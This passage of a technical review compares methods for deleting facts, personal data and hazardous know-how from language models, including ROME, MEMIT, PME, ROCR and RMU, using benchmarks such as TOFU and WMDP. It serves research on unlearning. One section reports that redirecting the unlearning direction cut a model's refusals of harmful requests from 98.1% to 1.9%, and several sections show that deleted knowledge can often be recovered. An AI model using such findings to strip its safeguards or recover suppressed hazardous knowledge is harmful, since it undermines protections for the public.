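The overall score is 1 minus the score on deleted facts, plus the score on facts to keep. An unedited model and a model that has forgotten everything both get 1.0. Since the model started at 0.82, a perfect deletion would get about 1.82. With merging, ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636 and slightly ahead of gradient difference at 1.596. Preference optimisation scored 1.123. Five questions per prompt worked best because longer prompts, though they reduced the number of edits further, were harder for the edit to cover.

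The improvement is large for such a simple change. The combined score doesn't show how much of the remaining loss was incomplete deletion and how much was damage to other facts. These figures also come from one model and one list. It is unclear why merging works. If the key comes from one token in a five-question prompt, it should differ from the key for the third question asked alone. Part of the effect may therefore come from the refusal spreading to similar prompts, which would also explain some damage to facts that should stay. Merging also requires a list of questions, so it helps with a passage only after someone has worked out every question the passage could answer.

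### Forgetting a tenth of the authors

TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, allows a stricter comparison because the authors exist nowhere else. A reference model trained on only 90% of the questions shows how a model behaves if it never saw the rest. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tried to delete the other 10% from a Llama-2 7B model trained on all of them.

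"Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the edited model and the reference model prefer right answers to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. "Utility" combines several scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. When ROME replaced each answer with the word "dummy", forget quality was 0.121, above the threshold, but utility was 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference model.

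ROME removed almost everything the model knew about the invented authors, including those it should have kept, and a fair amount of its general knowledge. On the authors it should have kept, the overlap with the right answers was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the reference model. On general facts it was 0.626, compared with 0.897. Part of the reason may be that TOFU has many questions about each author, so the edits kept writing to the same few keys.

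The target mattered too. When Hossain and Kagal used as the target a plausible wrong answer, or a polite reply that avoided the question, the model edited with ROME produced no output for many questions. Both targets are much longer than "dummy", and Jiang and colleagues' work on long answers would lead us to expect trouble with them.

None of the four gradient-based methods in the comparison passed the forget-quality test. Gradient difference kept utility at 0.589, but its forget quality was about $10^{-25}$. IKE did best overall, with a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473 when its prompts contained wrong answers. But IKE works only through the prompt, so the facts remain in the weights and are available to anyone who can run the model without that prompt.

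Neither deletion study included UnKE, AnyEdit or μKE, which can take a whole passage, so these methods have no comparable deletion results. The two studies' results apply to lists of questions with short answers.

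## Can it delete what a model holds about a person?

People who ask for erasure usually give a name and perhaps an email address, not a list of facts. Closed-form updates have almost stopped a model with 6 billion parameters from reciting contact details it had memorised, but these updates required the training text that came before each detail. A method that starts from the name alone lowers the probability of correct answers by 25% to 70%, depending on how the question is worded, and it treats two people with the same name as one.

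### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* explains that this right applies in certain circumstances. The organisation that holds the data (the "controller") has to find it. A shop can search its customer database for a name, but a language model has no records to search.

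The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reports that 32 authorities examined how organisations applied the right to erasure in 2025, and that 764 controllers answered their questions (EDPB, 2026). In an earlier opinion, the EDPB (2024) considered when an AI model counts as anonymous, which matters because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. According to a summary of the opinion by Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, regulators can respond to unlawful processing by ordering the deletion of particular people's data, of the training data or, depending on the facts, of the model itself.

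In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted guidelines on anonymisation and on web scraping for generative AI (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026). Europrivacy (2026) describes three tests for anonymous data: nobody can isolate an individual's record, link it to other data or infer information from it. The scraping guidelines are a first version, open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (PPC Land, *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), developers who take measures against memorisation will find it easier to justify collecting the data.

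Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that nobody can remove one individual's data from a trained model, and that a controller can only filter the output. Closed-form deletion is an attempt at this removal.

### Reciting a detail and connecting it to a name

Privacy researchers test for memorisation, in which a model recites a personal detail when given the words that preceded it in training, and for association, in which a new prompt containing the person's name is enough to produce the detail. In *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J for both, using email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

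When prompted with the preceding 200 tokens, GPT-J produced 537 correct email addresses, about 18% of all the addresses it wrote. With 50 tokens it produced 353. Four prompts that gave only the person's name produced a total of 101, and 94 came from the two that imitated an email header. The two plainer prompts, such as "the email address of John Brown is", produced 7. The association tests therefore include few prompts that a curious person might type, and the prompts that worked best resemble the training text.

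### Two choices of key

Private Association Editing (PAE), the method in the same paper, tries to break the link between a name and a detail. The editor fills in a card with the person's name, the detail, a harmless placeholder and a prompt such as "The mail address of John Smith is". PAE reads the key as MEMIT does, at the last token of the name after random prefixes, and searches for a value that makes the model write the placeholder. It then multiplies the change $r_i$ for each fact by

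$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert r_i \rVert + \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $v_i$ is the old value. This halves a change that is as long as the old value. The factor is always below 1, and Venditti and colleagues added it to keep the edited model close to the original.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, argue that models memorise private details more than they associate them with people, so their method, PME, edits the memorised text. For each detail, the editor feeds in the 200 tokens of training text that preceded it. The key is the vector at the last of these tokens, in every layer but the top one. Gradient descent then finds a target $x^*$ for the model's final state that makes it write a placeholder, and each layer $l$ receives a share of that target:

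$$v^{*l} = w^l x^*, \qquad w^l = \frac{x^l \cdot x^L}{\sum_{i<L} x^i \cdot x^L}$$

Here $x^l$ is the state after layer $l$, and $L$ is the top layer. A layer gets a larger share if the state after it already resembles the final one. MEMIT's equation then gives the new weights. Because $x^l$ includes everything the lower layers contributed, the share does not isolate layer $l$'s own contribution, but computing it takes only one extra run of the model.

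PME doesn't need a subject. Suppose a leaflet in the training data contains "To order a cake, write to", followed by Ana's address. PME can edit that passage even though her name isn't in it. PAE can't, because it has no name from which to compute a key.

Both papers used the same model and email addresses, so their results are comparable. Ruzzetti and colleagues also ran MEMIT with the training text as the prompt and the person's name as the subject. The table shows how many correct addresses GPT-J still produced.

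| Edit | 50 tokens of training text | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | Four prompts with only the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 476 | 537 | 101 |
| MEMIT, edited on the card | 203 | 301 | 368 | 62 |
| PAE, edited on the card | 173 | 256 | 325 | 58 |
| MEMIT, edited on the training text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| PME, edited on the training text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PAE removed about 40% of the addresses in the 200-token test. Venditti and colleagues write that it anonymised 60.52%, but that is the share that still leaked (325 of 537). The two MEMIT rows differ from each other much more than MEMIT differs from either of the newer methods. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from editing on the text that causes the leak, regardless of where the editor reads the key.

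### Web addresses and contextual secrets

The choice of key mattered more for other details. Ruzzetti and colleagues also collected phone numbers and web addresses, because links can contain login details. When they edited all the leaked items in GPT-J together, they reported that leaks under the memorisation tests fell from 2,655 to 5 with PME and to 20 with MEMIT. Under the association tests, leaks fell from 114 to 0 with PME and to 3 with MEMIT. The 2,655 total is probably too high, because their separate counts add up to 2,179. The difference of 476 matches the number of email addresses that leaked after 100 tokens, so the total may include that group twice. One item can also count three times, once for each length of prompt.

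Of the 20 leaks that remained after MEMIT, 18 were web addresses. For these, the researchers used the nearest person's name in the preceding text as the subject, but that person may have had nothing to do with the link. The name may also have been too far back to be included in the prompt. Before the edit, 200-token prompts extracted more web addresses than 50-token prompts (168 versus 112), but afterward they extracted fewer (4 versus 9). That would happen if the shorter prompts often left out the name and so never produced the edited key.

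MEMIT also changed the model's ordinary writing more than PME did. When the edited models continued book excerpts, their text had a similarity to the original model's of 0.90 after PME and 0.81 after MEMIT, where 1 means identical text. In six cases, the model edited with MEMIT produced a correct web address that it had not given before, which never happened with PME.

These are the strongest deletion results for personal data, but the memorisation tests used the same passages as the edits, and the 50-token prompt is the end of the 200-token one. Varying the prompt length is still useful, since GRACE left only 7 of 537 email addresses exposed at the length used for its edit but 313 of 353 at the shortest length. The tests don't cover a reworded passage or a second document that contains the same address. They also used only the model's most likely continuation, and repeated sampling might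 reveal more.

PME also requires the training data, which a developer has but an outsider who receives only the finished model usually doesn't. Someone must also use the name in the request to find every passage that contains the person's details.

Some private information has no string that an editor could replace. An email in which Ana cancels three weeks of meetings for treatment reveals an illness, even though it contains no number or address to swap for a placeholder. Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that secrets can depend on context, and that no editing method, including PME, can deal with such secrets.

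### Editing without a subject or a key

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) found in *REVS* that many memorised email addresses follow text with no clear subject, such as a request to send a decision soon. To include MEMIT in their comparison, they had to treat the last characters of the prompt as the subject and leave the relation empty.

Their own method, REVS, lowers the ranking of particular tokens among the model's possible next words. An exact address is useless if part of it is missing, so REVS targets only its two rarest tokens. For each one, it finds layers where the token ranks high and, within them, columns of the second MLP matrix that the prompt strongly activates and that give the token a high score. REVS multiplies each column by the model's output matrix to get the column's score for every token in the vocabulary. It lowers the target's score and converts the result back into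 a column. The conversion is approximate, so REVS repeats both steps until the token has fallen far enough.

REVS needs the exact secret and a prompt that produces it, but it doesn't need a triple. It uses neither gradient training nor a least-squares update.

The researchers tested REVS on 50 email addresses at a time in Llama-3 8B. Their deletion score reaches 100 when at least one of an address's two target tokens is no longer among the 100 most likely next tokens. REVS scored 59.7 and MEMIT 63.6, but REVS preserved 65.7% of the other memorised addresses and MEMIT 24.8%. For web addresses, REVS scored 78.2 and preserved 30.9% of the others. For email addresses in GPT-J, it scored 97.2 and preserved 69.0% of the others.

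The addresses meant to be preserved also belong to people, so losing them hardly harms privacy. But the figures show how far an edit for one person spreads to similar text about strangers. The combined score for deletion and preservation fell on longer lists of email and web addresses.

Ashuach and colleagues also searched the model's intermediate layers for the deleted tokens, as an attacker with the weights could. For web addresses, REVS resisted these attempts clearly better than the next-best method, scoring 82.8 against 56.7. For email addresses it scored 72.0, slightly below the 72.8 of an older editing method. After the edit, the model often replaced the original address with another plausible one, which may belong to someone else.

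### Several facts about one person

A request to delete everything about a person covers many facts. ROME and MEMIT derive the key from the person's name, so these facts all share one key. Duan, Duan and colleagues (*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, 2025) tested how this affects inserting facts. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 records each.

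Researchers compared six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, once with all the edits about one subject and once with a different subject for every edit. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods were generally weaker editors, but sharing a subject made little difference to their results. The researchers also tested the first edit in a sequence after making the last one. Its score was much lower if the last edit was about the same subject. The keys of two such edits had a similarity close to 1, as expected from the algebra.

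As the number of MEMIT edits per subject rose from one to three, the edits became less successful, but the scores for neighbouring facts and fluency stayed about the same, so ordinary quality checks would not reveal the problem.

Duan and colleagues did not test deletion or propose a remedy. Deletion that writes a refusal to a person's key can also affect facts outside the request, which may have contributed to the damage in Hossain and Kagal's ROME experiment.

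### Redirecting a name

If all the facts about a person share a key, an editor can change what the key stands for instead of deleting the facts one by one. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) does this with Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which makes a model treat one name as another. The paper's main example redirects Stephen King to Donald Trump.

The editor runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the keys at the name's last token, in one early layer. Sentences about Trump supply the average hidden state at the end of his name. ROCR then changes the matrix so that King's key produces an output shifted by $h_t - h_f$, the difference between the states for Trump and King. It uses AlphaEdit's projection $P$ to protect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The solution moves the layer's output for King's name by

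$$\Delta k_f = \frac{q}{1+q}\,(h_t - h_f), \qquad q = k_f^T P k_f$$

where $k_f$ is King's key and $q$ is the squared length of the part of it that the projection leaves free. The shift is never quite complete. If the protected sample contained King's own key, $q$ would be close to zero and the edit would do almost nothing.

ROCR needs only a name and a replacement, so it is the closest match to an erasure request. It involves no training and took 21 seconds per person on Llama-3 8B, while one of the gradient-based methods took up to 40 minutes.

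To test this, Ye and colleagues built ORT, a benchmark that asks about 200 well-known people in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question the model must answer character by character. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in Llama-3 8B. Gradient ascent trains a model to give texts about a person lower probability, and refusal training teaches it to decline questions about them.

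| Form of question | Before | Gradient ascent | Refusal training | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| Blank to fill | 77.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 31.3% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 54.0% |
| Answer spelled out | 42.5% | 36.3% | 34.3% | 30.3% |

Refusal training more than halved the probability of the correct answer for plain questions, the form closest to the refusal training data, but hardly changed it for multiple choice. The model had learned to refuse one kind of question but could still pick the right option from a list. Refusal training also cut the probability for plain control questions by 48%, so it often suppressed knowledge that the model should have kept.

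ROCR did best on all four forms and lowered the probabilities on the control questions by at most 7.8%. But its effect also depended on the form. The probability of the right answer fell by 71% for plain questions but by only 24.5% for multiple choice, where it stayed above one half. On Mistral 7B, ROCR preserved control knowledge best on three of the four forms, but some gradient-based methods deleted more when the answer had to fill a blank or appear letter by letter.

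The edited model gives fluent but false answers. When Ye and colleagues asked it for the title of King's first published novel, it answered *The Art of the Deal*. Asked where his family had settled when he was 11, it answered Queens and described King as "later known as Donald Trump". The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so replacing a private person's biography with a stranger's could create a new legal problem.

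Two variants don't redirect the name to another person. One redirects it to random noise, which deleted slightly less. The other redirects it to a vector that makes the model refuse to answer, which did better on some question forms but varied more between them. Finding that vector requires gradient descent. Redirecting to a famous person worked better than redirecting to an obscure one.

### Shared names, descriptions and other people's records

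The people in ORT are famous enough that their names usually point to one person, but private individuals often share their names with many others. If a baker and a surgeon are both called Ana Silva, ROCR computes the same key for both from sentences that contain only the name. Redirecting that key to delete what the model holds about the baker also changes its answers about the surgeon. PAE and name-keyed MEMIT have the same weakness, though they may do less damage because each edit targets a particular detail.

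The editor could use sentences that identify the right woman, but the identifying words would have to come before the name to affect the name's key. A key from "the baker Ana Silva" would be a worse match for a user's question that contained only "Ana Silva". A more specific key is therefore more likely to miss questions about her.

Name changes and nicknames cause a related problem, because another form of the name produces a different key. An edit for "Ana Silva" might have little effect on a question that uses her maiden name.

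ROCR edits the key for Ana's name, so it does not stop the model from answering a question that describes her without naming her, such as "What illness forced the owner of the corner bakery to sell?" It would do so only if the key for one of those words happened to lie close to the key for her name. PME could block a description that came right before a detail in the training passage, but only in that wording or something close to it. The same limitation would affect famous people, since a question about who wrote *Carrie* doesn't contain King's name.

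Other people's records also contain information about Ana. The newspaper item reports that she and her cousin Carla sold the bakery together. An edit to Ana's key doesn't change what the model has stored under Carla's name, so the answer to a question about Carla may still mention Ana, the sale and perhaps the reason for it. Someone could also infer more about Ana from what remains. To remove the direct mentions, an editor would have to change what the model holds about Carla, who has not asked for a deletion.

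Redirection can also damage the model's knowledge of Carla. If a prompt begins "Ana and Carla sold the bakery to", the state at "Ana" represents a different person, and the attention layers can carry it to later words. The model might then give the wrong buyer for a sale that was also Carla's. ORT's control questions measure damage to other knowledge in general, but testing this case would require questions that mention the deleted person and ask about someone else.

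## Can it delete procedures and hazardous know-how?

There appears to be no published closed-form method that deletes a procedure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, with a method that replaces rules of mathematics and physics, but they left out rules with many conditions. Researchers usually train a model to forget hazardous knowledge using whole documents about the field, or developers keep such documents out of the training data, and neither approach needs a subject or a relation.

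### A recipe as a list of triples

Here is a short recipe for custard:

> Whisk four egg yolks with the sugar. Heat the milk until it steams, then pour it slowly onto the yolks while whisking. Return everything to a low heat and stir until the custard coats a spoon. If it turns grainy, take it off the heat and whisk in a little cold milk.

As triples, it might become:

- (custard, contains, egg yolks)
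- (custard, contains, sugar)
- (custard, contains, milk)
- (milk, heated until, steaming)
- (milk, poured onto, egg yolks)
- (custard, cooked over, low heat)
- (custard, ready when, it coats a spoon)
- (grainy custard, remedy, cold milk)

Someone who had only this list would probably scramble the eggs. It leaves out the slow pouring and the whisking, and it doesn't place heating the milk before pouring it. It also leaves out the first half of the remedy, which is to take the pan off the heat.

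Choosing the subject is also a problem. As with a person's name, an edit to the key for "custard", the obvious subject, would miss questions that describe custard without naming it, such as "How do I thicken hot milk with egg yolks?".

Other dishes use the same steps. Cooks also pour hot liquid slowly onto eggs to make ice cream and some soups. Deleting that step makes the model worse at those dishes, but leaving it in gives the model most of what it needs to work out the recipe again. Hazardous fields have the same overlap, because much of their technique is ordinary laboratory or programming practice.

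### Facts inside instructions

An easier goal would be to leave the procedure alone and delete one fact it depends on, such as a temperature or a supplier's name. In *ScEdit*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested inserting such facts instead of deleting them. They took false facts from CounterFact, for example that Ford makes the Porsche Panamera, and had GPT-4 write questions whose answers depend on them, such as how to book maintenance for the car. GPT-4 also wrote step-by-step answers based on the true facts. The researchers cut off each answer just before the true object and checked whether the edited model preferred the false one there.

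| Model and method | False object preferred, direct prompt | False object preferred, inside instructions | Neighbouring facts intact, inside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 14.0% | 16.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.95% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.95% | 74.6% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3, ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% |

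After a MEMIT edit that almost always worked on the direct prompt, Llama 3 reverted to the old object in about two-fifths of the instructions. The test is harsh because GPT-4 based the earlier steps on the true fact, so they may already point to it. But the same would happen when a user pastes in half a set of instructions and asks for the rest. If deletion behaves like insertion here, a model that no longer gives a detail when asked directly could still include it in a step.

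### Reading the key at the verb or the object

A step such as "whisk the yolks" has a verb and an object but no named subject, so an editing method might take the key from the verb or the object. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* with statements like "Sunglasses block sun". Because a common-sense subject and verb can have many correct objects (an apple can be green or red), they asked the model to judge whole statements as true or false.

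GPT-2 XL initially scored 51.3% on the data set PEP3k, where guessing gives about 50%, and the noise-and-restore experiment from the ROME paper showed no clear location for the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the model until it reached 77.1%, after which clear locations appeared. They then corrected its remaining mistakes with a method they called MEMIT_CSK, which uses MEMIT's equation and reads the key at the last token of the subject, the verb or the object.

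On new statements from PEP3k, the verb worked best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 91.9, compared with 84.7 for the subject. On a second data set, 20Q, the object scored highest at 88.1 and the verb lowest at 79.0. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the best token varies with the data, so an editor would have to find it by testing for each kind of knowledge.

The edits also carried over least well to statements that used a synonym for the edited word. After edits at the verb on PEP3k, the model gave the corrected judgement for 71% of statements with a synonym for the object, but only 34% of those with a synonym for the verb. The model accepted 31.1% of statements giving reasons for a judgement both before and after the verb edits. One such reason, for "Furnishings do not make noise", is that furnishings are inanimate objects.

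These experiments corrected judgements in fine-tuned models and did not delete any knowledge. Recipes would add a difficulty because their steps usually start with a verb. In "Soil absorbs oil", the state at "absorbs" already contains information about soil, but the state at "whisk" depends on whatever came before the step. A key read there would either match only one exact text or affect every recipe that involves whisking.

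### Concepts and rules

An editor could also try to change a general concept and hope that the particular cases follow. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the definitions of 452 concepts, such as "publisher", with those of other concepts, then checking whether the model still placed known examples, such as Victoria University Press, in the old category. On Llama-2 7B, ROME and MEMIT inserted the new definition more than 90% of the time, but only about a third of the examples left their category. On Mistral 7B, between 11% and 17% did. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), a series of ROME edits to concepts also damaged Llama-2 faster than the same number of edits to facts.

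If deletion follows the same pattern, removing the definition of a class of tools would leave most of what the model knows about the individual tools. Redirecting the name of the class to another concept, as ROCR does with people, would probably leave that knowledge in place too.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied 200 rules, each in three forms: a formula, a description in words and a worked example. An edit might teach the model that the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ is $\sqrt{a+b}$ instead of the correct $\sqrt{ab}$. Their noise-and-restore experiments on GPT-J traced formulas and descriptions to layers 2 to 4 and worked examples to layers 13 to 15. The effect was strongest at the last subject token for every form. Their method, DMLE, therefore solves MEMIT's least-squares problem separately for the two groups of layers.

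With plain MEMIT, GPT-J reproduced 88.9% of the edited statements but scored only 11.3% on a test of whether it held the new rule consistently across all three forms. DMLE raised these scores to 95.0% and 84.9%, and GPT-J then applied the new rule correctly to numbers in 59.2% of cases, up from 23.1%. DMLE did far worse on Llama-3 8B, scoring 54.2% on the edited statements and 45.9% on consistency.

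Most of this gain seems to come from editing all three forms of a rule together, and the choice of layers explains less of it than the paper suggests. On Qwen2 7B, consistency was 19.6% for the MEMIT baseline, which edited each form separately, and 87.6% for DMLE. Editing all three forms in the same block of layers was enough to raise consistency to 82.5%. Using separate layers did help the model apply rules to numbers.

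A deletion would presumably have to cover every form as well, and a procedure has more forms than a formula. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also excluded rules that were very long, heavily conditional or dependent on specialist assumptions, because these were hard to express cleanly in three matching forms. Those criteria exclude most practical instructions. AnyEdit can store a longer text chunk by chunk, but it teaches the model to recite that particular text. A person can carry out the same procedure from many different texts.

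### Unlearning from documents

Research on hazardous knowledge mostly relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous material or is a component of it, and removed anything they considered sensitive. To check that the public questions were a fair substitute for the sensitive ones, the researchers tested models on 122 of the removed biology questions, which they kept private. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

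The forget set, meaning the material the model should lose, consists of documents. For biology it contains the research papers behind the questions, and for cybersecurity it contains passages from GitHub that a language model rated as relevant. The training never uses the questions themselves, because the aim is to remove a whole field from a limited sample of it. The method in the paper, CUT, is an early form of what later work calls representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to minimise

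$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\lVert h(x) - (h_0(x) + c\,u) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the state in the original model, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the states for hazardous text a distance $c$ in the direction $u$, and the second holds the states for ordinary text in place. CUT gets $u$ by comparing the model's states for a prompt that calls it a novice in the field and one that calls it an expert. RMU generally uses a fixed random vector. Both need gradient descent, but they update the MLP weights of only three layers.

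The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT. Random guessing would score 25%. The last four rows come from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge.

| Questions | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
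| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The MMLU average understates how much the models lost on subjects close to the target. Both fell to about the level of guessing on virology, which doctors need, and Yi lost 38 points on computer security. Documents about a hazardous field are full of knowledge that harmless fields share. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving vetted professionals access to the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm.

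A newer method, from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), also unlearns from the WMDP documents. It scored lower than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU.

### Side effects of the chosen direction

The direction in which RMU moves hidden states may itself have effects. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents a particular concept. When they used a direction linked to refusal, Llama-3 8B's average score on the WMDP questions fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, and its MMLU score barely changed. But the model now refused 100% of the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8%. When they instead removed the refusal direction from the states for hazardous text, the model's refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98.1% to 1.9%.

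The training text in both cases came from biology and cybersecurity, so the change had spread far beyond those documents. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU scores would have missed it.

The researchers deliberately chose the directions that produced these effects. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept, and random vectors mostly had small side effects. Mistral 7B was an exception. Its accuracy on sentences with a positive tone fell from 89.8% before unlearning to 6.1% afterwards, because nearly all its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". Dang and colleagues accept that their own variants may only mask the knowledge.

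### Facts, skills and multiple choice

WMDP tests both facts and skills. By its own breakdown, 1,090 of its 2,225 cybersecurity questions require the model to analyse machine code, program functions or network data, which takes more than recalling a fact. The paper reports a single score for cybersecurity, so it does not show whether unlearning affected the two kinds of question differently.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts or merely hides them. They ran an unlearning method on a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because knowing one fact doesn't help in guessing another, any improvement on the last fifth must come from information still in the weights. With Llama 3 8B and three gradient-based methods, including RMU,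 the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. For two of the methods, recovery was below 35% when the facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Tests on invented people, such as TOFU, may therefore overstate how durable deletion is for knowledge from the original training.

For their retraining test, Deeb and Roger had to remove the skill questions from WMDP, because many share a template and draw on similar facts. They filtered out questions containing phrases such as "What is the output", along with near-duplicates. Their strict filter left 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, and most of the discarded ones were false positives. They say that their method can't test whether a capability such as coding has been removed. Training a model on some coding tasks makes it better at others,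 so an improvement after retraining could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

The evidence that unlearning hides facts is therefore much stronger than any evidence about skills. In an essay on the same work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that the gap may be smaller than it looks because most skills depend on facts. For example, someone who doesn't know Python's syntax can't write Python. He also says removal can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, rediscovering what it has lost, or reading it in the prompt.

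A multiple-choice score near 25% shows that the model no longer picks out the right answers in that format, but the retraining results make clear that it doesn't show the knowledge is gone. Li, Pan and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. That was reasonable given their evidence, although fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the score in their tests too.

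A high score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of know-how, because a model may pick each right answer and still be unable to put the steps together. In a question about making custard, for example, it could choose "add cold milk" from four options but fail to give that advice at the right time. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may miss hazards that appear only when a model helps with a whole task. A better test would be to have the model guide someone through a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, then check the result.

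### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove hazardous text before training, which avoids the question of whether the knowledge is hidden or gone. The objections have been mostly practical, including the effort and cost. Roger also points out that a filter must remove enough that a capable model can't guess the rest, without harming the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and that trials on small models can't fully predict the result.

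In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that excluded text about dual-use biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than any closed-form or gradient-based deletion has produced. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

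## Can a deleted fact be worked out from the facts that remain?

A deleted fact can often be worked out from the facts that remain, at least after gradient-based deletion. A model may stop stating that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* to argue that deletion should also dismantle the knowledge that supports the unwanted fact. There is hardly any direct evidence on this for closed-form deletion, so arguments either way rely on insertion experiments and the algebra of the update.

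If the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano has been deleted, a user can still work it out by asking the model about Fuji's summit and then about craters. The model can also combine those two facts internally when asked what kind of mountain Fuji is. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, the conclusion may appear there even if the final answer omits it. Blocking the model's own inference doesn't stop a user from collecting the facts separately. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model inferred the fact or still stored it, which matters because gradient-based deletion tends to hide facts rather than remove them.

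### Collecting the supporting facts

Wei and colleagues modelled the person who collects the pieces. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples, each with a confidence score. To get the score, they ask the model whether a triple is true, offer the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and calibrate the probabilities $p_i$ of the three answers. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it is evenly split. A triple enters the graph if the model chooses "Yes" and $H$ is at most 1.

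The procedure looks for paths of up to three triples that lead from the deleted fact's subject to its object. The candidate triples come from YAGO3-10, a knowledge base of more than a million triples built partly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini is then given only the collected triples and their confidence scores, and rates from 0 to 5 how firmly the deleted fact follows from them. The deletion score is the average relative drop in this rating, so 1 means the fact can no longer be inferred and 0 means nothing has changed. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also compute the score by giving o4-mini only the deleted triple.

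On 50 facts, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. When the judge and the students disagreed, the students had often missed a path among 50 to 100 triples, or the judge had overlooked an inference that took several steps. A stronger judge would probably find more of these inferences.

The experiment covered 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and five gradient-based methods in four variants each. In most of the 40 runs, counting the supporting facts lowered the deletion score by at least 20%, and in more than half by over 30%. These percentages overstate the effect because many runs had deleted almost nothing to begin with. One score fell by 108%, but only from 0.037 to −0.003.

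Only four runs had a direct deletion score above 0.4 and also left the model's answers about at least 80% of neighbouring facts unchanged:

| Model | Method | Deletion score, fact alone | Deletion score, with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Negative preference optimisation | 0.690 | 0.585 | 94% |
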